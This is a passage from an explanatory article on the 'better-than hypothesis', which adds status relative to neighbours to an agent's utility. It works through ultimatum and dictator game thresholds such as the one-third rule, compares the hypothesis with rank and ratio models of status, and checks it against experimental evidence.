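# Better-than hypothesis utilities: status relative to neighbours as a term in an agent's utility, and its effect on cooperation

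## The games, the idea of a utility function, and where the hypothesis comes from

The better-than hypothesis (BTH) is the assumption that people act mainly to raise their status relative to others. Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues (2017) named the idea and used it in a computer simulation of a small society in *Modelling community formation driven by the status of individual in a society*. Jan Snellman and Kimmo Kaski worked on it at Aalto University in Finland, and Rafael Barrio, their co-author throughout, at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. In the hypothesis's usual form, each agent (a simulated person who follows a few simple rules) tries to increase its own wealth plus the sum of its leads over its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. Economists normally assume a different goal, and the difference shows most clearly in a few very simple games.

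### Utility and self-interest

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure. *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), mentions a proposal to use the term "preference indicator function" instead, since the numbers only record a ranking. A player is rational in this sense if they have a consistent ranking and act to get the highest-ranked outcome within reach. This doesn't restrict what the player prefers, so someone who gives up money to make a stranger richer or poorer can still be rational.

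Suppose a worker can choose between two bonus schemes. In the first, the worker and a colleague each get $5, and in the second, the worker gets $6 and the colleague gets $10. A worker who cares only about their own pay assigns the second outcome a higher utility. A worker who hates earning less than a colleague may assign the first a higher utility without making a mistake.

Economists have usually also assumed that a person's utility depends only on what that person receives, which Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call the self-interest hypothesis. The assumption predicts behaviour well in laboratory markets for a uniform good. In work that began in the 1950s, Vernon Smith found that these markets settle quickly at the outcome theorists calculate for purely self-interested traders, and hundreds of later experiments have had the same result.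 This is weaker evidence about motives than it seems, because, as Fehr and Schmidt point out, a competitive market can leave fair-minded traders no affordable way to act on their concern for fairness, so they behave like everyone else. Two people dividing a sum of money have far more room to act on that concern.

Researchers use the word "selfish" in different ways. In *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, Camerer and Fehr call people self-interested if they do not care about the outcomes of others. By that standard a status seeker is not self-interested, because their neighbours' money enters their utility with a minus sign. Thielmann and colleagues, however, count the wish for the largest possible lead as a selfish motive, along with greed and spite. The purely selfish player of standard game theory is selfish in Camerer and Fehr's sense, because this player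 is indifferent to other people's money and so neither kind nor competitive.

### Five games

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a purely selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest coin and keeps the rest.

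The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player divides the money and the other must accept the division. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but many people in that role give some away.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff), with T > R > P > S. Thielmann and colleagues use the values 7, 5, 3 and 1:

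| Payoff to the first player | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | R = 5 | S = 1 |
| **First player defects** | T = 7 | P = 3 |

A purely selfish player defects, because defecting earns 7 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 3 rather than 1 if the other defects. Two such players get 3 each, when they could have got 5 each by cooperating.

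The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Lowering T from 7 to 4 in the table, with the other numbers unchanged, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cooperating becomes the best reply to cooperation, and defecting remains the best reply to defection. A purely selfish player therefore does best by matching the other's choice. With these numbers, cooperating gives the higher average payoff only if the chance that the other cooperates is above two thirds.

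The linear public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with four players and a pot that doubles, where each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although if all four put in $10, each would receive $20.

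Experimenters pay these amounts in money, and theorists have to specify how money translates into utility. Fehr and Schmidt like the simplest games because the selfish move of an ultimatum responder or a dictator is easy to see. A player who avoids it has most likely done so on purpose, so the choice reveals something about the player's motives. These results are the first test of any utility function proposed to replace the self-interest hypothesis.

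### Adler, Veblen, Duesenberry and Festinger

Snellman and colleagues trace the better-than hypothesis (BTH) to Alfred Adler, the Viennese doctor who founded the school of individual psychology in the early 1900s. Adler held that people universally strive for superiority, a view he reached through patients whose troubles he attributed to feelings of inferiority. Snellman and colleagues note that his school explains many human actions as attempts to avoid inferiority. Adler's ideas match the BTH only partly. In his later work, superiority meant mastering one's own difficulties as much as defeating other people, and he thought that a healthy person combines this striving with a feeling for the community, which he called social interest. An agent whose utility is the sum of its leads over its neighbours strives for superiority but has no social interest.

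Thorstein Veblen brought a similar motive into economics. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he described conspicuous consumption, which is spending meant to be seen by others. His best-known illustration is a hand-wrought silver spoon, which is hardly better for eating soup than a machine-made one. Economists now use the term "Veblen goods" for things people want mostly for the status they confer, and Snellman and colleagues use this idea to interpret the fixed ranks of the agents in their first simulation. They also apply the BTH to the question of why diamonds cost more than water when only water is necessary for life. They reason that everyone alive must have water, so owning it sets nobody apart, whereas owning a diamond does. Since the nineteenth century, however, economists have explained the difference without referring to status, on the grounds that water is so plentiful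 that one more glass of it is worth very little.

After Veblen, most economists dismissed the desire for distinction as "sociological" while their theory became more formal. *Social Status in Economic Theory* (Truyts, 2010) describes this shift and lists James Duesenberry among the notorious exceptions. In 1949 Duesenberry argued that a household's saving depends more on its place in the income distribution than on its income as such. His utility function rises with a person's own consumption divided by a sum of other people's consumption, weighted by how much each of them matters to the comparison.

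The BTH agent resembles Duesenberry's consumer, but Duesenberry used a ratio, so his consumer gains nothing when everybody's consumption doubles. Snellman and his co-authors use differences in money, so when all wealth doubles, an agent's leads and deficits double too, and its utility changes. In both approaches the size of the gap matters, so a BTH agent in first place still wants to pull further ahead. Truyts contrasts Duesenberry's function with one that Robert Frank proposed in 1985, in which only a person's rank counts and it makes no difference whether the next person down is a dollar or a million dollars behind.

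In his theory of social comparison (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want to know how sound their opinions are and how good their abilities are. When they have no objective measure, they compare themselves with other people, preferably people not too different from themselves. He added that people also feel pressure to keep improving their abilities. Snellman and his co-authors do not cite him, but their later models also limit whom agents compare themselves with. In *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game* (Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018), each agent compares itself only with its neighbours, because it does not know anyone else's wealth.

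The better-than hypothesis concerns a motive, unlike the better-than-average effect, which is a bias in self-assessment where most people rate themselves above average.

### Three papers and a puzzle

The 2017 paper introduced the "better than-hypothesis" as the assumption that the dominant force in social interaction is people's wish to enhance their "value" or "status" relative to others. Snellman and colleagues had large hopes for it. They suggested that a single principle of this kind might lie behind several theories that had grown up separately, among them inequality aversion (the dislike of unequal outcomes, which economists often invoke to explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game) and social dominance theory, in which people's main social motive is to build and preserve hierarchies. Three papers apply the hypothesis:

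- In 2017 Snellman and colleagues calculated the lowest offer that a status-seeking responder accepts in the ultimatum game, and then simulated agents with fixed ranks who disagree about which end of the ranking is the top.
- In 2018 Snellman and colleagues had agents play the dictator game over and over with their neighbours, while each was free to form new links and cut old ones.
- Snellman, Barrio and Kaski (2020), in *Social structure formation in a network of agents*, mixed the dictator game with the ultimatum game, so that the receiver could turn down some of the offers.

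In all three, agents are rational as in standard theory, or approximate that rationality by trial and error, but they pursue a different goal. Snellman and colleagues describe the 2018 model as a possible way to explain how choices that seem to throw money away can be rational.

The new goal seems to make the problem worse. A dictator who keeps all of a $10 stake finishes $10 ahead of the other player. Each dollar given away shrinks that lead by $2, because one player loses it and the other gains it. Somebody who wants to be ahead therefore has more reason to keep the money than somebody who only wants money. In 2018, Snellman and colleagues conceded that it was not obvious whether status-seeking agents would form bonds of any kind, let alone in order to play the dictator game. In 2020, they asked more generally why competition for superior positions does not prevent people from forming structured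 societies.

They offer two answers. The 2020 answer is that people depend on one another to survive. Snellman and colleagues accept the implication that people would not develop complex communities without pressure from the environment or society. For this reason, the 2018 and 2020 simulations include a living cost, an amount the program takes from every agent each cycle, which agents can replace only by playing with others. The 2017 answer is that social ties themselves bring status, so a person who wants high status has to consider other people's feelings.

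The second answer is riskier. Economists long had a convention against explaining odd behaviour by changing the assumed preferences. Fehr and Schmidt recall that this was thought to open "Pandora's Box", because the right preferences can explain anything. The 2017 paper runs into this problem. In an experiment by John List, dictators who could take money from the other player as well as give it often took most or all of it. Snellman and colleagues suggest that an ordinary dictator gives because he still feels bound by social norms, and that a dictator who takes may feel "better" than others for breaking the norms with impunity. Status then explains both giving and taking, but nobody could have used it to predict which would occur. The later models avoid this difficulty by measuring status only by wealth. This is cruder than Adler's or Veblen's notion of status, but it makes predictions that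 experiments can contradict.

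## How the absolute and relative terms combine

In the later BTH models wealth is the only measure of status, so an agent's goal fits on one line. Call the agent i, its accumulated wealth vᵢ, and the wealth of one of its neighbours vₗ. In 2020 Snellman and colleagues gave the agent's utility as

Uᵢ = vᵢ + Σ(vᵢ − vₗ)

where Σ is an instruction to work out the bracket for each neighbour and add up the results. The agent's own wealth, standing alone, is the absolute term. The sum of its leads is the relative term, and a deficit counts as a negative lead. An agent with $10 whose two neighbours have $4 and $13 has a lead of 6 and a deficit of 3, so its utility is 10 + 6 − 3 = 13.

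Agents act on changes in this number. Between an earlier time T₀ and a later time T₁, the "change of status" is

Δᵢ = [vᵢ(T₁) − vᵢ(T₀)] + Σ[vᵢ(T₁) − vₗ(T₁)] − Σ[vᵢ(T₀) − vₗ(T₀)]

The first bracket is the agent's ordinary payoff, the only term a purely selfish player would consider. The two sums add the growth of its leads over the same neighbours. If nobody's wealth changes, Δᵢ is zero, so an agent rejects any deal that would make Δᵢ negative.

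### What a dollar is worth

Nothing in the hypothesis itself fixes the value of a dollar of lead against a dollar in hand. Snellman and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that the two terms could have different coefficients, and set them equal for simplicity. Writing λ for the relative weight brings that choice into the open:

Uᵢ = vᵢ + λΣ(vᵢ − vₗ)

At λ = 0 this is the purely selfish player, and at λ = 1 it is the BTH agent. The agent's own wealth appears once in the absolute term and once more in each comparison. With k neighbours, collecting those appearances gives

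Uᵢ = (1 + λk)vᵢ − λΣvₗ

For the agent with $10 this is 3 × 10 − 17, which is again 13. In 2018, Snellman and colleagues regrouped the change in status the same way, with λ = 1, to find out how one agent can affect another's status. The first agent can give the second money, give money to the second's other neighbours, or become richer itself.

With λ = 1 and four neighbours, a dollar that goes to the agent alone adds 5 to its utility, and a dollar that goes to one neighbour subtracts 1. If all five people get a dollar, the agent's utility rises by 5 − 4 = 1. The rise is 1 for any λ and any number of neighbours, because a gain that everybody shares doesn't change the agent's lead over any neighbour. In this example, the agent would therefore rather have $1 to itself than see all five receive $4 each, and it is indifferent at $5 each.

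The same arithmetic determines when an agent will pay to harm a neighbour. An agent with one neighbour loses 2 in utility for each dollar it spends and gains 1 for each dollar the neighbour loses, so it will pay $1 to make that neighbour lose more than $2. With four neighbours, it will pay $1 only if one of them loses more than $5. An agent with k neighbours loses more utility by giving a dollar to one of them (k + 2) than by burning it (k + 1).

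Dividing the utility by 1 + λk rescales it without changing the agent's choices. The result is vᵢ − wΣvₗ, where w = λ/(1 + λk) is the effective weight on one neighbour's loss relative to the agent's own gain. For λ = 1, w is 1/2 with one neighbour, 1/5 with four and 1/11 with ten. However large λ becomes, w stays below 1/k, so an agent with only one neighbour won't pay a full dollar to destroy a dollar of that neighbour's money, even if it cares about almost nothing except its lead.

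Because one agent's lead over a neighbour is that neighbour's deficit, the relative terms cancel across the society if every link runs both ways and all agents share the same λ. Total utility then equals total wealth, so moving money between rich and poor leaves it unchanged. This sets the BTH apart from the other common ways of modelling comparison. In *Inequality, Happiness and Relative Concerns*, Ed Hopkins (2008) surveyed those models and concluded that inequality aversion implies less happiness where there is more inequality, whereas models in which other people's income always lowers a person's utility can imply the opposite.

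### Why existing gaps drop out

The utility is linear, meaning that each extra dollar counts the same however many dollars came before it. Starting wealth therefore cancels out of the change of status, which reduces to

Δᵢ = (1 + λk) × (own gain) − λ × (sum of the neighbours' gains)

An agent $1,000 ahead of its neighbours and an agent $1,000 behind them rank any set of options identically, provided they have the same number of neighbours. The one behind therefore tries no harder to improve its position than the one ahead. In their 2017 analysis of the ultimatum game, Snellman and colleagues assumed that both players start with the same money, but the result is the same whatever each player starts with.

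Linear utility is hard to believe as a description of people. Snellman and colleagues remarked in 2018 that a dollar means something different to a beggar than to a millionaire, yet their formula gives it the same value for both. Linearity also makes agents neutral towards risk, so they are indifferent to a coin toss for $100 whether they are rich or poor, ahead or behind.

The simulations contain one exception, in which existing wealth does matter. The program never lets wealth fall below zero, so an agent with no wealth loses nothing when it cannot pay its living cost, and its neighbours cannot increase their lead over it by making it poorer. This effect comes from the floor on wealth, and the utility is still linear.

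### Adding up neighbours or averaging them

Economists who model comparisons on a network often have people compare themselves with the average of their neighbours. Bramoullé and Ghiglino do so in *Status Consumption in Networks* (2024), and contrast this with the practice in experimental economics of comparing a player with each other person in turn. Both cases are covered by a formula from Ghiglino and Goyal's *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* (2010), a market model in which neighbours' consumption lowers a person's utility. Li, Zenou and Zhou restate the formula in *When Do Markets Work?* (2026). A person's utility is their own consumption x plus α × S(n) × (x − the neighbours' average), where α is the strength of comparison and n the number of neighbours. If S(n) = 1, the person compares with the average. If S(n) = n, the average gap is multiplied by the number of neighbours, which gives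 the sum of the gaps, as in the BTH.

When the relative term averages over an agent's k neighbours, each dollar the agent gains adds 1 + λ to its utility, whatever k is, and each dollar one neighbour gains subtracts λ/k. The table shows how much neighbours must lose, at λ = 1, before the agent will pay $1 to cause the loss.

| Neighbours | One neighbour loses: sum | One neighbour loses: average | Every neighbour loses: sum | Every neighbour loses: average |
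|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over $2 | over $2 | over $2 each | over $2 each |
| 4 | over $5 | over $8 | over $1.25 each | over $2 each |
| 10 | over $11 | over $20 | over $1.10 each | over $2 each |

Under either rule, an agent with more neighbours has less reason to hurt any particular one. The rules differ when something affects all the neighbours at once. An averaging agent gives wealth and status the same relative weight however many neighbours it has. A summing agent with ten neighbours cares almost only about status, and would lose $1 to make each of the others lose $1.11.

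Snellman and colleagues call the two terms equally important, but this is true only of an agent with one neighbour. For an agent with ten, status outweighs wealth ten to one, and a modeller would have to lower λ to 1/10 to keep the terms equal. In simulations where agents make and cut links, this balance changes whenever an agent gains or loses a neighbour. The papers don't discuss this side effect.

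Data on peer influence give a little guidance on which rule is more realistic. Liu, Patacchini and Zenou (2014), in *Endogenous peer effects*, tested whether American adolescents respond to the total effort of their friends or to the average. Students tended to conform to their friends' average effort in studying, while both the total and the average mattered in sport. The test concerned friends' effort, so it bears only indirectly on envy of their money, but it suggests that no single rule fits every activity.

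### Choosing neighbours by the formula

Existing gaps matter again once agents can choose their neighbours. Adding a neighbour j changes the relative term by λ(vᵢ − vⱼ), so an agent gains by linking to anyone poorer and by cutting links to anyone richer. Without any money changing hands, the agent with $10 would raise its utility from 13 to 16 by dropping the neighbour who has $13, and then to 24 by befriending someone who has $2.

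An agent that sums its comparisons with neighbours gains from linking to anyone poorer than itself, whereas an agent that averages them gains only if the newcomer is poorer than its current neighbours' average. For example, if an agent with $10 and neighbours at $4 and $13 meets somebody with $9, linking to them adds 1 to its utility under the sum. Under the average, the link raises the benchmark from $8.50 to $8.67, which makes the agent slightly worse off.

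The poorer partner loses exactly what the richer one gains. If links require consent from both sides, only equals will link, and even they will be indifferent. Langtry (2022), in *Keeping up with "The Joneses"*, reached a similar result in a more detailed model, where people value their consumption relative to a weighted sum of their friends' consumption and also get some direct benefit from each friendship. When they can choose their friends, they separate into classes whose members all consume the same amount. In the same model, some skilled workers accept lower pay at a less productive firm because their co-workers there earn less than they do.

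Taken literally, then, the BTH utility predicts that agents prefer low-status neighbours. By contrast, Yiyi Li writes in *Getting Ahead of the "Joneses"* that people dislike lagging behind their group but gain status from belonging to a higher-status one, which can make upward comparison worthwhile. The BTH utility gives an agent no benefit from its neighbours' high status.

The simulations of the dictator game and of its hybrid with the ultimatum game avoid the difficulty by using a separate rule for links. Under this rule, an agent judges others by how their actions have changed its status and ignores the existing status gap between them. The 2017 simulation counted both that gap and the esteem a new friend would bring, and a link could form only if both agents gained.

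### Rank, ratio and distance

The BTH measures status by the difference in dollars between an agent and its neighbours. Robert Frank instead measured it by a person's rank in the distribution of some visible good. Under his rule, the agent with $10 gains no status from another $2, because it still has less than the neighbour with $13. Another $4 would move it past that neighbour, but any dollars beyond that would add no status. For the BTH agent with two neighbours, each of those dollars adds 3 to its utility.

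Truyts points out a flaw in Frank's version. Suppose ten people all buy the same car. If rank is the share of people who have no more than you, all ten have the highest possible status and nobody has a reason to buy a better car. Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko fixed this in 2004 by combining that share with the share of people who have strictly less. With equal weights, each of the ten then scores 0.5, and the first to upgrade rises to 0.95. The BTH doesn't need this fix because it treats a tie as a lead of zero, which any extra dollar increases.

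Caring about rank also changes attitudes to risk. In *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (1992), Arthur Robson let people care about both their wealth and their rank in its distribution. Somebody who would otherwise avoid gambling may then accept a fair bet if a win would take them past many people and a loss would let only a few overtake them, whereas a BTH agent has no such reason to gamble.

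Under Duesenberry's ratio, an agent's existing wealth also affects how much it will pay to make its neighbours poorer. Suppose an agent cares only about its own money divided by its neighbours' average. If it has twice the average, it will pay up to $2 to bring that average down by $1, and if it has half the average, it will pay at most 50 cents. A BTH agent with one neighbour will pay at most 50 cents in either position. The ratio agent can also lose from a handout that benefits a BTH agent. If an agent with $10 has neighbours who average $5 and everybody receives $5, its ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, while a BTH agent in the same position is better off by 5.

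Economists have mostly applied these ideas to conspicuous consumption, where people divide their income between visible goods and everything else. In *Cardinal Sins?* (2021), Hopkins measured status by combining two average distances, one to the people who spend more on visible goods and one to the people who spend less. The parameter α sets how much it hurts to be behind, and β sets how much it hurts to be ahead, so a negative β means being ahead is pleasant. If β = −α, status reduces to α times the gap between a person's visible spending and the mean. This is the relative term of the BTH in its averaged form, with deficits and leads weighted equally.

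In Hopkins's cases, the way status enters utility determines whether people respond to each other's spending. In one case, status is added to the rest of utility, as in the BTH. With β = −α and a convenient choice for the rest of the utility, everybody spends α/2 more on visible goods than they would without status concerns. However strong those concerns are, nobody's choice depends on what others spend. In another case, status enters through a logarithm, and people do respond to each other. At α = 0.5, visible spending rises by 10 cents for every dollar added to average income, even for people whose own income has not changed.

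The choice between rank and distance also affects whose gains hurt whom. In Hopkins's account of the rank models, each person's spending depends only on the incomes below their own, so a windfall for the very rich does not affect the middle class, but a gain at the bottom does. Hopkins and Kornienko, in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009), found that raising the lowest incomes intensifies competition and can leave people in the middle worse off, even when their own incomes have risen. In the BTH, an extra dollar for any neighbour, rich or poor, lowers the agent's utility by λ. Evidence that spending by the rich affects spending by others counts against pure rank. Hopkins also cites a study by Brown and colleagues (2008), perhaps the only direct test of the two, in which a combination of rank and distance fitted best.

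In Hopkins's rivalrous case, where people enjoy being ahead, everyone would be better off if they all spent less on display. BTH agents don't spend on display, because the others see their wealth directly, but they may still waste money by paying to hurt a neighbour.

### Several kinds of status

In 2017 Snellman and colleagues also wrote down a version for people who measure status in more than one way. It sums over all other players instead of only the linked ones, and it repeats the same expression for each item that confers status:

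Uᵢ = Σ over items of (1/Nᵢ) × [own amount + Σ(own amount − other's amount)]

Nᵢ is a normalisation factor that converts units of the item into units of status, and it can vary by item and by person.

Suppose Anna has $5,000 and three trophies, and Ben has $7,000 and none. Both count $1,000 as one unit of status, but Anna counts a trophy as one unit and Ben counts it as a tenth of a unit. Anna therefore sees herself as 2 behind on money and 3 ahead on trophies, a lead of 1. Ben sees himself as 2 ahead on money and 0.3 behind on trophies, a lead of 1.7. Each is ahead by their own measure, which would be impossible if money were the only measure, because the relative terms would cancel. Competition for status therefore need not be zero-sum if people disagree about what deserves it.

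The formula is flexible, but it has no rule for setting the factors, so the Pandora's Box problem arises again. The later papers avoid this problem by counting only money.

### What an agent has to know

To work out its change of status, an agent must know how much its neighbours' wealth has changed, which is why the 2018 agents compare themselves only with neighbours. In 2020 Snellman and colleagues also assumed that an agent knows what each neighbour receives from the neighbours the two share. Linearity means that an agent needs only the total change in its neighbours' wealth, whereas an agent that cared about rank would need to know who stands just above and just below it.

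In a laboratory game, each player can work out what the other has, because the experimenter tells both how much there is to divide. In ordinary life, though, people seldom know how much money their neighbours have. Hopkins bases status on consumption for this reason, and refers to a study by Ori Heffetz in which cigarettes, cars and clothes were the most visible purchases and insurance and underwear the least. Someone who judges a neighbour's wealth by their car can easily be wrong, whereas a simulated agent always knows what its neighbours have.

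## The lowest offer such an agent accepts

The best-known result of Snellman and his co-authors is the lowest offer that a BTH responder accepts in an ultimatum game, which follows from the utility function in a few lines.

### The one-third rule

Call the sum 1 and the responder's share s. A responder who accepts gains s while the proposer gains 1 − s, so the responder's lead over the proposer changes by s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Any offer below half makes this negative. With relative weight λ, accepting changes the responder's utility by

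s + λ(2s − 1)

Refusing changes nothing, so the responder accepts when

s > λ/(1 + 2λ)

At λ = 1 the threshold is one third. At λ = 0 it is zero, and the responder accepts any positive amount, as a purely selfish player would. A larger λ pushes the threshold towards one half but never past it. Snellman and colleagues noted in 2017 that a responder who ignored the absolute term would accept nothing less than half.

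Suppose the sum is $10 and λ = 1. An offer of $3 puts the responder $4 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the responder refuses. Accepting an offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the responder accepts. Accepting and refusing are worth the same at an offer of about $3.33.

Envious responders were modelled before the BTH. Kirchsteiger (1994), in *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, gave the responder the utility y − bx, where y is the responder's money, x is the proposer's, and b is a number between 0 and 1. This is the BTH utility for an agent with one neighbour, and b is its effective weight, so λ = 1 corresponds to b = 1/2. Kirchsteiger left b open, but Snellman and colleagues fixed it by counting the two terms of the BTH utility equally, which gave them a number to compare with experiments.

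The lowest offer a responder accepts depends on whom she compares herself with. If she has k neighbours and only the proposer among them stands to gain from the deal, she accepts any share of at least λ/(1 + λ(k + 1)). At λ = 1 this threshold is one sixth with four neighbours and one twelfth with ten. A student who compares herself with the proposer and nine friends outside the laboratory should therefore accept 84 cents out of $10. The one-third rule holds only if she compares herself with the proposer alone during the game.

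### What responders and proposers do

In the first ultimatum experiment, by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4, a 30% share that a BTH responder would also refuse. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

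*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Half of the experiments used sums of $10 or less. Refusal was about 13 percentage points more common where responders had to state in advance which offers they would accept (the strategy method). A BTH responder has the same threshold under either procedure.

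Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, that they refuse offers below a third often enough to make such offers a poor choice for the proposer, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero below 20%. Snellman and colleagues compared their calculated value of one third with a figure of about 30% for the lowest offer people usually accept. They called the agreement close, which is fair for a calculation with no fitted numbers.

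The hypothesis fits proposers less well than responders. At λ = 1, a BTH proposer's gain from an accepted offer is 2 − 3s, which falls as the offer rises, so a proposer who knew the responder's threshold would offer just over a third, as Snellman and colleagues concluded in 2020. Yet the most common offer is half. An accepted offer of 40% is worth 0.8 to a BTH proposer and an accepted half is worth 0.5, so the proposer should choose half only if responders refuse the 40% offer more than 37.5% of the time. A purely selfish proposer should choose half once the refusal rate passes about 17%, so status seekers should offer half less readily than selfish players do. A defender could answer, as the 2017 paper does for fairness in general, that people need the goodwill of others to gain status, but players who meet once and anonymously have little goodwill to win.

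Experience doesn't move play towards a third either. Güth and Kocher cite a study in which people played 100 rounds with changing partners. Proposers quickly came to offer an equal share, and responders came to demand one. Only a responder with a very large λ insists on nearly half.

The best evidence for a relative term comes from games with two rounds. In an experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, a responder who refused the first offer could propose a division of a smaller sum. According to Kirchsteiger, 81% of these counteroffers would have given the responder less money than the offer they had just refused. A purely selfish player would not do this, but a BTH agent might. Suppose the sum shrinks from $10 to $4 between the rounds. Accepting $3.50 in the first round leaves a BTH responder $3 behind the proposer, so it is worth 3.50 − 3 = 0.50 to them. Keeping $2.60 of the remaining $4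 puts them $1.20 ahead, so it is worth 2.60 + 1.20 = 3.80.

### Larger sums

The threshold is a share, so a BTH responder who refuses $2 out of $10 also refuses $2,000 out of $10,000. This is nearly right over the range of sums that most laboratories can afford. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that a sum 48% larger reduced refusals only as much as one extra percentage point in the share offered. For an offer of 40% of $10, raising the sum to $14.80 gives the responder another $1.92, while raising the share to 41% gives another 10 cents, and both changes reduce refusals equally.

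Proposers seem to expect this. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 experiments that varied the amount at stake, with 3,233 participants in total. In the ultimatum game, the share offered hardly differed between high and low stakes (0.02 standard deviations). Dictators, whose recipients cannot refuse, gave slightly smaller shares when the stakes were higher (0.14 standard deviations). These figures are for offers, however, and proposers may keep their offers up with larger sums because they have more to lose from a refusal.

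Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested much larger stakes in 2011. In villages in northeast India, they used sums from 20 rupees to 20,000 rupees (about $410, or some 40 weeks' wages). Proposers offered smaller shares of the larger sums, and responders almost never refused at the largest. A BTH responder would refuse a tenth of the largest sum, which is four weeks' wages. A defender of BTH could argue that the instructions lowered λ by framing the game as purely about money, since they told proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. The simpler explanation is that λ shrinks when refusing means giving up a lot of money, which a linear utility with a constant λ cannot represent.

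### One threshold for everybody

Turning the formula round gives the λ implied by a person's lowest acceptable share, λ = s/(1 − 2s):

| Lowest acceptable share | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 1 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 45% | 4.5 |

If everybody had λ = 1, every responder would refuse $3 out of $10 and accept $3.50. Experiments don't show such a sharp cutoff. According to the 2020 paper *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers*, about half of responders in industrialised societies refuse offers of 20% or less, and the other half accept them, although a responder with λ = 1 would always refuse.

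An average near 30% is therefore weak support for a rule that gives everybody the same threshold. Six people who insist on half and four who accept anything also average 30%, though λ = 1 describes none of them. Inequality-averse responders can also have the same threshold, and estimates of how thresholds vary from person to person are part of that theory. The average does rule out a population made up entirely of purely selfish responders.

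A single λ known to all players also fails to explain refusals, because proposers would never make an offer that was sure to fail. Kirchsteiger solved this by treating envy as private information, so that proposers sometimes underestimate it and offer too little. A defender of the BTH can make the same assumption, which explains both why responders refuse some offers and why cautious proposers offer more than a third. But one third is then at best the threshold of a typical person, not a rule that holds for each individual.

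### Offers made by chance

The BTH responder considers only the money each player ends up with, but people also care how the offer came about. In 1995 Sally Blount asked responders for the least they would accept out of $10. The average was $2.91 when the offer came from a person who would keep the rest, and $1.20 when a random device made the division. For any given offer, the other player got the same amount either way, so a BTH responder's threshold should be the same in both cases.

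Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, found two faults with Blount's design. Participants who faced human proposers, unlike those who faced the random device, had first decided in both roles, which may have changed how they thought about the offer. In one treatment the experimenters secretly made the proposals themselves, and some participants may have noticed.

Their own experiment used a different game. Two players, A and B, start with 12 points each. A can take up to 6 points from B, or give B up to 6, which the experimenter triples. B can then give points to A, or spend up to 6 points on punishment, and each point spent removes three from A. In one version A chose the first move. In the other, the experimenter rolled dice in front of B, with odds copied from the choices of earlier players. Both groups of Bs saw those odds, so they had the same expectations.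 Bs reacted much less strongly to the dice than to a deliberate choice. When the dice decided, 30% of Bs behaved like purely selfish players, compared with none when A chose. On average, though, Bs still responded to outcomes decided by dice.

A BTH agent would fail this test in a more basic way. At λ = 1, each point B spends on punishment costs B 2 units of utility and gains B 3, so B should spend all 6 points whatever A does, even after a generous gift. In the version with human choices, 61% of Bs rewarded kindness, and two thirds of these also punished unkindness.

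The proposer's alternatives also matter. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), proposers could offer 2 points out of 10 or choose one other division, which varied between four games. The table shows how often responders refused the 2 points.

| The proposer's other option | Refusals of 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 for each player | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
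| none (the same 8–2 division) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, nothing for the responder | 9% |

For a BTH responder, 2 points are worth 2 − 6 = −4 in all four games. Varying λ between people doesn't help, because people with λ above a third would refuse in all four games and everyone else would accept in all four.

The best reply is to concede that money is only part of status. An offer of $2 from somebody who could have offered $5 is an insult, and a responder who accepts it loses standing. Blount's averages allow a rough estimate of the size of that loss. Her chance condition implies λ of about 0.16, at which accepting $2.91 from a person should still be worth about $2.25 to the responder. To make the responder hesitate, the insult would have to lower their status by the equivalent of roughly $2.25. The reply is plausible, and Snellman and colleagues' 2017 formula has room for several kinds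 of status. But nobody has a rule that predicts the size of the loss, so it would have to be estimated afresh for every set of alternatives. As it stands, the relative term can explain only the 18% who refuse when the proposer had no choice.

### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

In an ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick named the impunity game in 1995.

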